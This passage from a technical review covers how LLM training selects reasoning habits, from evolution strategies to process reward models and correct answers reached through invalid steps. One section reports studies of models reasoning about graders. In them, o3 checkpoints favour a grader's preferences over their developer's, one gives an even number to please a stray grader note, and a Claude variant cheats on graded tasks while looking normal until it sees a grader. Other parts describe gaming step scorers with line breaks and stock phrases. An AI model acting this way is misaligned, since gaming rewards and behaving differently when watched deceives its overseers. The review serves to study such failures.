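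Developers also save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and may release the one with the best benchmark score. Because there are only a handful of candidates, luck plays a large part in the selection. If ten checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 50% and were tested on independent sets of 100 questions, the best score would average about 58%. Real checkpoints from one run are usually tested on the same questions and resemble each other, so the best score is inflated less. The released model also keeps every trait of the winning checkpoint, including those unrelated to its score.

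### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy selects among models directly. It makes $N$ copies of the model, adds a different set of small random changes $\varepsilon_i$ to all the weights of each copy, and gives each copy a score $R_i$ on a batch of problems. A common form of the update then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\text{std}(R)}\,\varepsilon_i$$

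The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Apart from scaling, the sum is the covariance between the score and each weight's random change, so it is Price's selection term with weights in place of traits. The method works without backpropagation or token probabilities.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to several billion parameters by randomly changing their weights, using only 30 altered copies per update. Researchers had long assumed that this approach would be too wasteful for models of that size. Qiu and colleagues reported better results than PPO and GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They also reported less reward hacking and more consistent results across runs. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tests an even simpler method, RandOpt, which tries random changes to the weights, selects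 the altered models that do well and combines their predictions. Its central claim is that models good at particular tasks lie densely around the pretrained weights. If that is right, a developer can find one by trial and error, without computing gradients.

An evolution strategy should be less likely to reward a one-off lucky answer than methods that score individual rollouts. Each altered model can answer a whole batch of questions, always writing its most probable next token, and its score reflects its results across the batch. But this should give no protection against a shortcut that works on most of the batch.

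The two-step example in the previous section shows the limit. If the model samples its answers and starts out picking the right operation a quarter of the time, which is below the threshold, small changes to the weights would still favour the wrong procedure. Only changes large enough to take the model past about 42% would show that the right procedure scores better. Larger random changes might therefore escape such traps, but in a real network they would also damage other skills.

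It is unclear whether any of this makes reasoning sounder. Nobody seems to have graded the reasoning steps of models with matched final accuracy to compare training by filtering, an evolution strategy and GRPO. Results on Countdown can't answer the question, because only the final expression is checked. The reports of less reward hacking are encouraging, but a model can write invalid steps without exploiting the score.

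### Tracking a trait through reinforcement learning

Price's equation also applies to gradient training, with a different measure of fitness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) defines a reply's fitness as its probability after an update divided by its probability before. This ratio averages 1. If a reader can identify a trait from the text alone, its value for a given reply doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote the reply. The transmission term is then zero, and the change in the trait's average equals the trait's covariance with the ratio. The paper calls a trait a *hitchhiker* if training spreads or suppresses it although the reward doesn't target it.

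They first used GRPO to train a table of probabilities covering 512 prompts with 16 possible replies each. Each reply had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and they made a second property, which did not affect reward, more or less common among the high-quality replies. Although the reward stayed the same, the second property spread when it was more common among high-quality replies and declined when it was less common among them.

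Their test on a language model is closer to ordinary reasoning. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, and was rewarded only for being correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then measured whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. They ran each condition three times, and each run had 100 updates with 16 questions and eight replies per question.

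Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or there had been none, the effect at the end of training was near zero. A model that follows every suggestion can't score above the suggestions' accuracy, which was 50% in one of the conditions where models did this, while a model that does the arithmetic could score 100%. Training seems to have settled on the strategy that earned reward sooner. The habit is a doubtful example of hitchhiking and is better described as a shortcut, because following a suggestion that is right 75% of the time directly earns reward.

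The sum of the covariances matched the measured change in suggestion-following to within 0.033 in every condition. Soubki and colleagues found a similar match inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on school-level word problems. They followed 15 features of the network's internal activity, and the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98. They froze the layers in which they measured the features so that the transmission term would be zero, and they acknowledge that this may be impractical in real training.

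Price's equation is true by definition, so these matches don't test it. They show that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate the covariance. Calculating the probability ratio also requires the updated model, so the method can explain a change only after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism and leave forecasting to future work.

The covariance also doesn't show why a reply became more probable. The reply may have earned reward, or it may resemble others that did. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) addresses this question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause. They report testing the framework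 on several models and reinforcement learning set-ups. They argue that debates about how training changes a model have so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give the two sides something to test. For reasoning, the most useful result would be a way to distinguish steps that spread because they lead to right answers from steps that merely accompany them.

### Learning what the grader rewards

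Working out what the grader wants and supplying it could earn reward on almost any task. In the *behavioral selection model*, Redwood Research argues that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes its own selection, starting from how likely the pattern was beforehand. *Physics of RL* adds a mathematical toy model in which more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to become dominant, even if it starts out rare. The odds formula illustrates why initial rarity may do little to prevent this. A habit found in one rollout in a million, with the same 10/9 advantage as before, would reach half of all rollouts after about 131 rounds of ideal filtering.

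In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied what a model wrote during a stretch of capabilities-focused training that went into OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They found an increase in *metagaming*, their word for reasoning about tests, feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. By the end, according to OpenAI, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers had trouble telling whether the model thought it was in training. The model might also correctly recognize a safety test about refusing dangerous instructions but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obedience. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* used simplified tests and found that the model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as this training went on.

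Written reasoning is an incomplete guide, since a model may act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July, therefore measured behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbook pages. In one copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader's preference and $D$ the developer's, the measure is

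$$\text{Grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed its developer's preference over the grader's would have a negative gap. Without a conflict between the grader and another authority, a model might adopt the grader's preference only because it assumed everyone shared it, or because the documents kept mentioning comprehensions.

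The researchers applied this to several checkpoints of a capabilities-focused o3 run without safety training, using three features of coding style. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was the user, the developer or an invented EU regulation. The gaps stayed small when they set these other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

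The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept the promise depended heavily on whether its documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or completion, while the difference was small for the early checkpoint. In a separate example, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number and also saw a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

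Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit flaws in its scoring. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with a weaker tendency to exploit such flaws shifted much less. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, each to please a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the correct authority for all three.

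The main doubt is how far the result applies to released models. Later safety training might have taught the o3 checkpoints to follow their developer, and a rule about for-loops is an odd thing for a company's leadership to care about, so the test may have been biased toward the grader. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* asks whether later safety training explains why the released o3 scored lower there than the late checkpoint. The commenter also quotes the earlier work as reporting that reasoning about reward increased when safety-trained models received more capabilities training, though the researchers hadn't looked into this closely. The 33-point gap in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b suggests that the tendency can persist in a released model. The method may also stop working on stronger models, which could recognize the invented documents as false.

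An experiment at Anthropic suggests that such a habit can stay hidden in ordinary use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks but refused harmful requests as reliably as the normal model, until the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible to it.

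All these results come from models trained with reinforcement learning. A filter on correct answers or an evolution strategy would also reward a good guess about the grader, but nobody seems to have measured the grader gap in models trained only with those methods.

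## Rewarding steps instead of answers

A program can compare a final answer with a key, but no key lists every valid step a model might write. Developers who want to reward steps therefore usually train a second model, called a *process reward model* or step scorer, to judge them. They hope it will penalize invalid steps such as striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, even though the answer is right. In experiments since 2022, step scorers have been good at choosing among finished solutions but much less dependable as the reward in reinforcement learning.

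### Wrong steps behind right answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison between feedback on reasoning steps and feedback on final answers. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of solutions with correct final answers that contained at least one wrong step. To measure trace error, they had people read 200 such solutions from each of ten models.

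Some models learned from their own solutions, filtered for right answers as in STaR, and others learned by imitating solutions written by people. The researchers also trained two scorers. After each step, the answer-trained scorer predicts whether the final answer will be right, while the step-trained scorer predicts whether the steps so far are right. For the step-trained scorer, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. At test time the system sampled 96 solutions to each problem and chose one by majority vote or with a scorer. For reinforcement learning, the researchers repeatedly sampled candidates, kept those a scorer rated highest and fine-tuned the model on them.

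| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Filtering for right answers | Answer-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Answer-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
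| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The filtered model got nearly as many answers right as the imitating model, with one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds, but its right answers more often contained a wrong step. The size of that difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. With majority voting, the filtered model's trace error is 7.9% if both annotators must object to a solution and 31.7% if one objection is enough. The imitating model's figures are 4.8% and 18.0%. Some of the errors were only bad English. In the paper's example, the model correctly works out how many face masks a man uses in two days, but writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

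The answer-trained scorer judged steps rather well. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the network than computing the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. Using this scorer as the reward lowered trace error to 5.5%, even for a model given only answer labels and five worked examples.

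In the last two rows of the table, reinforcement learning with the step-trained scorer did no better than with the answer-trained one, in answers or in steps. When the models wrote a single solution instead of choosing among 96, they got 34.4% of answers wrong with the step-trained scorer and 31.2% with the answer-trained one. This wasn't a clean test, because the step-trained scorer had few labels and started from the weights of the answer-trained one. It also selected among candidates one step at a time, while the answer-trained scorer selected among whole solutions.

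### Eight hundred thousand step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. A model built on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

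To make the labels more informative, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but that their current scorer rated highly. They estimate that this selection makes each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions end in a right answer, so most of the data concern errors in failed solutions, and a scorer can learn comparatively little from them about false positives.

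The main test used best-of-*n* selection, in which the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and a scorer picked one solution per problem. The step scorer estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to rate the whole solution. Its choice had the right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an answer-trained scorer and 69.6% for majority voting. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3% respectively. The test did not use any of these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, through reinforcement learning or otherwise. A program graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so the 78.2% may include solutions with faulty reasoning.

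The two scorers had trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with small models, using their large step scorer in place of human labellers. They trained one group of small scorers on step labels, another on the large scorer's verdict on each whole solution, and a third on whether the final answer matched the answer key. All three groups used the same solutions, with between 1 and 200 per problem. Step labels gave the best results at every number of solutions per problem, and whole-solution verdicts gave better results than the answer key. Since the verdicts don't locate the error, their advantage over the key probably comes from rejecting false positives. Step labels improve results further because they show where the first mistake is. Nearly every solution to a hard problem has a mistake somewhere, so marking the whole solution wrong gives a scorer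 very little information.

This also partly explains why DeepMind found no advantage. In the OpenAI data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of answer labels, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind made.

### Step labels without people

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human judgements. *Math-Shepherd*, a widely used alternative, cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model finish it several times. As *MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on scoring steps in problems with images, describes it, the step's label is based on the proportion of these continuations that reach the right answer. The technique is called Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability by random sampling. With $K$ continuations, the label for the solution up to step $i$ is

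$$\hat v_i=\frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{K}$$

For its Monte Carlo baseline, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) draws eight continuations per step from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some versions of the Monte Carlo method give each step a soft label, which is the proportion of continuations that succeed. Others use a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the developers of Math-Shepherd trained a scorer and then used its scores as rewards for PPO.

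A label of this kind depends on what the model does after the step, so a false step can score well if later steps repair it. Suppose the task is to reduce 84/126, and compare two possible opening steps, with invented but plausible success counts:

| Opening step | True? | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The greatest common divisor is 21." | No, it is 42 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
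| "84 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 and 126 = 2 × 3 × 3 × 7." | Yes | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |

After the false step, the model divides by 21 and gets 4/6. In seven of the eight continuations it then reduces 4/6 to 2/3, and in the other it stops too early. After the true step, the model has to collect the common factors and makes a mistake three times. The false step therefore gets a higher soft label than the true one, but the same hard label. A human labeller following DeepMind's instructions would mark the false step as a mistake because it contains incorrect information.

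Sampling more continuations would make the labels less noisy but wouldn't remove this problem. A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of success, the same quantity that ideal credit assignment uses, so it is a more detailed outcome reward and doesn't measure whether a step is valid. The label also depends on which model writes the continuations. If that model always reduced 4/6, the false step would get a perfect score.

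The opposite error is common on hard problems. If a model succeeds from a correct step only one time in 20, all eight continuations will fail about two times in three, and the hard label will mark the step as wrong. Results on ProcessBench fit this pattern. In this test, a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores for two scorers built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scores 62.5 on grade-school problems but 7.7 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels scores 68.2 and 44.3 on the same two sets.

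### When a model trains against the scorer

In their paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers gave reasons besides reward hacking for training it without step scorers. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step is right, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. They also thought that retraining a scorer to keep up with the model would take more computation and complicate the process. They still considered step scorers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not worth the overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

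Many scorers treat each line or paragraph as a step, so the model being trained can raise its reward by changing its line breaks. If a scorer gives every step a 98% chance of being correct and multiplies the results, an argument in ten steps scores 0.82, while the same argument split into 20 steps scores 0.67. If the scorer adds the results instead, the 20-step version scores twice as much as the ten-step version.

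Errors in the scorer also do more harm in training than in selection. When a scorer picks among solutions from a fixed model, those solutions mostly resemble the scorer's training data. Reinforcement learning, however, keeps changing the model to produce more of whatever the scorer overrates. For this reason, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which proposes programmed checks on individual steps, argues that learned scorers bring back the vulnerability to gaming that automatic answer checks had removed.

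In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on MATH problems, with the product of its step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the only reward. On a set of hard problems, the scores rose quickly while the number of correct answers hardly changed. The model had learned to produce tidy numbered steps and stock words that scored well. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 10.0%, compared with 24.8% for ordinary GRPO. The damage was much smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 40.9% instead of 42.0%, so the small model's collapse shouldn't be taken as typical.

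### Keeping the answer check in charge

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, trains with ordinary GRPO unless every answer in a group is wrong. The answer check then gives no information, so VeriGate uses step scores instead. This happens often, since the untrained small model gave no correct answer to 45.6% of the MATH prompts.

Once the scorer supplies the rewards, each step's reward is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same rollout. The method then normalizes these sums across the whole group, as GRPO does with rewards, and applies each step's normalized sum to every token in that step. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the six benchmarks, calculated from the paper's individual results.

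| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Answer check only (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores when all answers are wrong, otherwise the answer check | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards without the answer check | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from letting the answer check override the scorer. Adding that rule to the product of step scores raises accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's more elaborate step rewards add about one point. The paper reports average relative improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the small model and 12% for the larger one. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the larger model's 12% comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where it solved three of 30 problems instead of two.

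Agrawal and colleagues also prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums for a prompt in the same way doesn't change the step rewards. The proof doesn't cover a stock phrase that slightly raises every step's score, because an early step's sum includes more later scores and would rise more. Three equally good steps that score 0.8 each would get sums of 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, so the first would get the most credit merely for coming first. For the hardest prompts, training also relies most on the scorer, whose scores match correctness less well on harder problems in the paper's own comparison.

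As evidence of better reasoning, the researchers report that a second scorer, trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, gave VeriGate's solutions an average score of 0.142, compared with 0.033 for those of the model trained on step scores alone. This suggests that VeriGate exploits the first scorer less, but scores of this kind are weak evidence that the steps are valid.

### Learning to judge steps from answers

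Other recent work tries to get a good step scorer without step labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the idea that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Their scorer estimates, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that an error has already occurred. It then combines these estimates into one prediction for the solution, giving more weight to the higher ones:

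$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training adjusts the scorer until $\hat p$ predicts whether the final answer is wrong. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the worst step dominates. Using only the highest error probability would be closest to the original idea, but when the researchers tried it, the scorer gave meaningful estimates only at the end of the solution, which is enough to predict whether the answer is wrong. Their main experiments use $\alpha=1$, which follows the idea only loosely. For example, error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 combine to 0.52, which is closer to the plain average of 0.37 than to the worst step's 0.9.

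Jia, Fang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on Math-Shepherd's solutions, discarding the step labels. On ProcessBench, the smaller scorer averaged 37.6, against 30.9 for the next best method that didn't use human step labels. The larger scorer averaged 40.2, against 38.1. They had chosen $\alpha$ by testing the larger model on one of ProcessBench's four parts, and without that part the larger model's lead is only about one point. In best-of-*n* selection on 500 MATH problems, the method averaged 55.2% across three models and three sample sizes, against 54.2% for the best competitor. They leave reinforcement learning with the scorer to future work. They also acknowledge that some right answers rest on flawed reasoning. The training labels mark those solutions as having no wrong steps.

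Fan and colleagues instead have the judge reason in writing. In their method, TIPS, a language model writes a chain of thought about a solution, labels each step and gives a verdict on the final answer. The model is trained with GRPO and rewarded only when its verdict is correct. Since checking the steps is a good way to reach the verdict, the reward also favours careful checking. Training on just 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than every other trained scorer in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters. OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9 without this training.

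The method depends on the written reasoning. A version of a related model that gave only labels gained 0.7 points on ProcessBench, while the version that reasoned first gained 13.9. The method can also fail in a way that verdict accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging answers while its step judgements peaked early and then deteriorated, probably because it had found some shortcut to the verdict.

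Training made the judge much better at assessing steps but only slightly better at choosing answers. When it picked among eight solutions from another model, its choice was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training. A perfect judge would have reached 78.1%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right. Picking a good answer requires only telling right solutions from wrong ones, which the untrained judge already did fairly well. Locating errors more accurately would matter more for correcting a solution or rewarding its individual steps, but Fan and colleagues mainly tested judging and selection.

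### Step and answer rewards at equal cost

None of these experiments compares step and answer rewards in reinforcement learning with both labelling and computation costs held fixed. They still give some idea of when step rewards are worth the cost.

If a problem has a reliable answer key, labeling answers takes almost no work. The DeepMind experiment gives little reason to expect a limited number of human step labels to do better than the nearly unlimited outcome feedback that a key provides. Without a key, somebody has to read each solution to decide whether it is correct, and Lightman and colleagues point out that this amounts to looking for the first mistake. Recording where the mistake is adds very little work. Their controlled comparison suggests that step labels are then the better use of the labeler's time, at least for training a scorer that selects answers.

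Monte Carlo labels replace the human reader with computation. Drawing eight continuations after each of the first nine steps of a ten-step solution produces about as much text as 36 complete solutions. GRPO could use the same computation for more rollouts. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has about a 15% chance of containing a right answer, and adding 36 more raises that chance to about 59%. More sampling is therefore a serious alternative to VeriGate, whose main comparison with GRPO does not adjust for the computation needed to run a scorer larger than the small model it trains. On problems the model almost never solves, though, more rollouts won't help, and a step scorer may be the only source of reward.

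Answer accuracy does not measure whether a model's steps are valid. In DeepMind's experiment, rewarding a model through a learned scorer improved both its steps and its answers, but a scorer trained on answer labels did this as well as one trained on step labels. The experiment used school problems on which wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Step labels should help most on problems where wrong steps often lead to right answers, because answer labels would train the scorer to approve those steps. Nobody seems to have tested this by running reinforcement learning with both kinds of scorer on such problems and having people grade the steps.

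## Correct answers reached through invalid steps

DeepMind's researchers found wrong steps behind some correct answers even on school exercises. Harder problems can produce many more of these false positives. Several groups have counted them since 2025 but disagree about whether training on final answers reduces or entrenches them.

### Six ways to be right by accident

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts false positives, meaning solutions that reach the correct answer through invalid steps, by type. The researchers used PPO and an outcome reward to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of ways bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training read the solutions,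 marked the false positives, and assigned each to a type on the list or described a new type.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero, but the solution is $x=2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests $n=1,2,3$ and declares a rule for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right answer after confused work that does not lead to it | 21 |
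| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these errors are much more serious than others. Most neglected preconditions could be fixed by adding a sentence, but a miracle step has no argument to repair. In one example, the model had to find two functions and, after two failed attempts, wrote down the correct pair, $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, without deriving it. It then checked the pair for $n=1$ and declared it correct for every $n$.

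The researchers also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that the small model had only ever answered correctly through invalid reasoning. Human annotators graded one solution per problem from each model. The reasoning was invalid in 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Invalid reasoning was unusually tempting on these problems, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary use. The annotators found o4-mini's solutions so brief that they were hard to judge.

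### Solved problems and recalled answers

The researchers measured how much false positives inflate benchmark results by comparing ordinary pass@k (pass@N in their notation) with *verified pass@N*, which counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also sound. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged the reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the small model's ordinary score kept rising with more attempts, but its verified score levelled off at around 64 attempts. At 1,024 attempts the verified score was 26.7%, or about eight problems. The paper gives the gap between the two scores as 31.2 points. If that figure is also for 1,024 attempts, the model found the right answer to about 58% of the problems, but for more than half of those it never found a sound solution.

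Miracle steps may occur because the model remembers the answer from pretraining. To test this, the researchers told the model to give a final answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most probable answers. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the samples, depending on the benchmark. It included the right answer for 83% of the miracle steps and 63% of the other false positives.

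This is consistent with the model recalling an answer and then failing to build an argument for it, but it doesn't prove that this is what happens. With sixty-four guesses, a model could get some answers right by chance, since many are small whole numbers. It may also be able to work out an easy answer without writing anything down. The researchers describe the link with memorization as a correlation and mention easy problems and guessable answers as alternative explanations.

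### The case for outcome rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. But they argue that outcome rewards still push models towards good reasoning, because valid chains of thought lead to correct answers more often.

Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with a valid chain, $\alpha$ the chance that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an invalid chain. If the group of rollouts is large and contains both right and wrong answers, the average GRPO advantages are

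$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{valid}]=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{invalid}]=-\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training favours valid chains on average, however rare they are at the start. This is the same as a task-advantage ratio above 1, with "write a valid chain" as the operation. Wen and colleagues expect the condition to hold because pretraining gives models a strong sense of logic. They acknowledge that it can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers, in which case training may reinforce the bad reasoning.

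In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with outcome rewards, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With enough attempts, the base model matched and sometimes overtook the trained one on ordinary pass@K. Other researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that reinforcement learning adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues then used *CoT-Pass@K*, which, like verified pass@N, counts an attempt only if both its chain of thought and its answer are correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts. Its lead was clearest on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorized because they came out after its training data was collected.

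The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. It examined each chain three times, and the researchers scored the chains under three rules, which required at least one favourable verdict, a majority, or all three. The trained model scored well even under the strictest rule. The researchers also checked verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems. In one, four points on a hyperbola form a rhombus and the task is to find a bound on the square of a diagonal. The untrained model wrongly claimed that the rhombus must be a square but still got the right answer, 480. Repeated verdicts reduce random errors by the judge, but all three will miss any kind of mistake that the judge consistently overlooks.

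The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the untrained model soon found valid solutions. There was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

### How both sides can be right

Suppose 20% of a model's reasoning chains are valid and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 80% are invalid and reach it 30% of the time. Out of 100 chains, 18 reach the right answer validly and 24 invalidly. The average GRPO advantage is +0.97 for valid chains and −0.24 for invalid ones, so training favours validity, as Wen and colleagues say. Yet 24 of the 42 rewarded chains, or 57%, are invalid, and each gets the same +1.18 advantage as a rewarded valid chain.

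If the success rates never changed, this would do little lasting harm. Repeated filtering for right answers would triple the odds of a valid chain each round, and its share would rise from 20% to 43%, 69% and then 87%. But invalid chains are not all alike, and filtering also selects the most successful kinds. Suppose 16 of the 80 invalid chains use a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time, and the other 64 succeed only 13.75% of the time. The average for invalid chains is still 30%, so Wen and colleagues' condition still holds at the start, but the outcome is very different:

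| Rounds of filtering | Valid | Shortcut | Other invalid | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 16% | 64% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 43% | 36% | 21% | 75.8% |
| 3 | 51% | 48% | 1% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 20 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 93.5% |

By the third round, almost all the remaining invalid chains use the shortcut, so invalid chains succeed 94% of the time and valid ones 90%. The condition that valid chains succeed more often no longer holds, and from then on accuracy rises slowly as validity declines. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$, the success rate of invalid chains, to fall during training as spurious reasoning disappears, but selection among invalid chains raises it.

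How often a model reaches a correct answer through invalid steps depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that 45.7% of an outcome-trained model's correct answers on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, came from flawed reasoning. A blind guess on that test is right a quarter of the time. The figure was only 15.5% on the 2024 AIME and 10.9% on the 2025 AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Memorized problems have a similar effect. If a model can recall the answer regardless of the reasoning it writes first, valid and invalid reasoning succeed equally often, so the reward no longer favours either.

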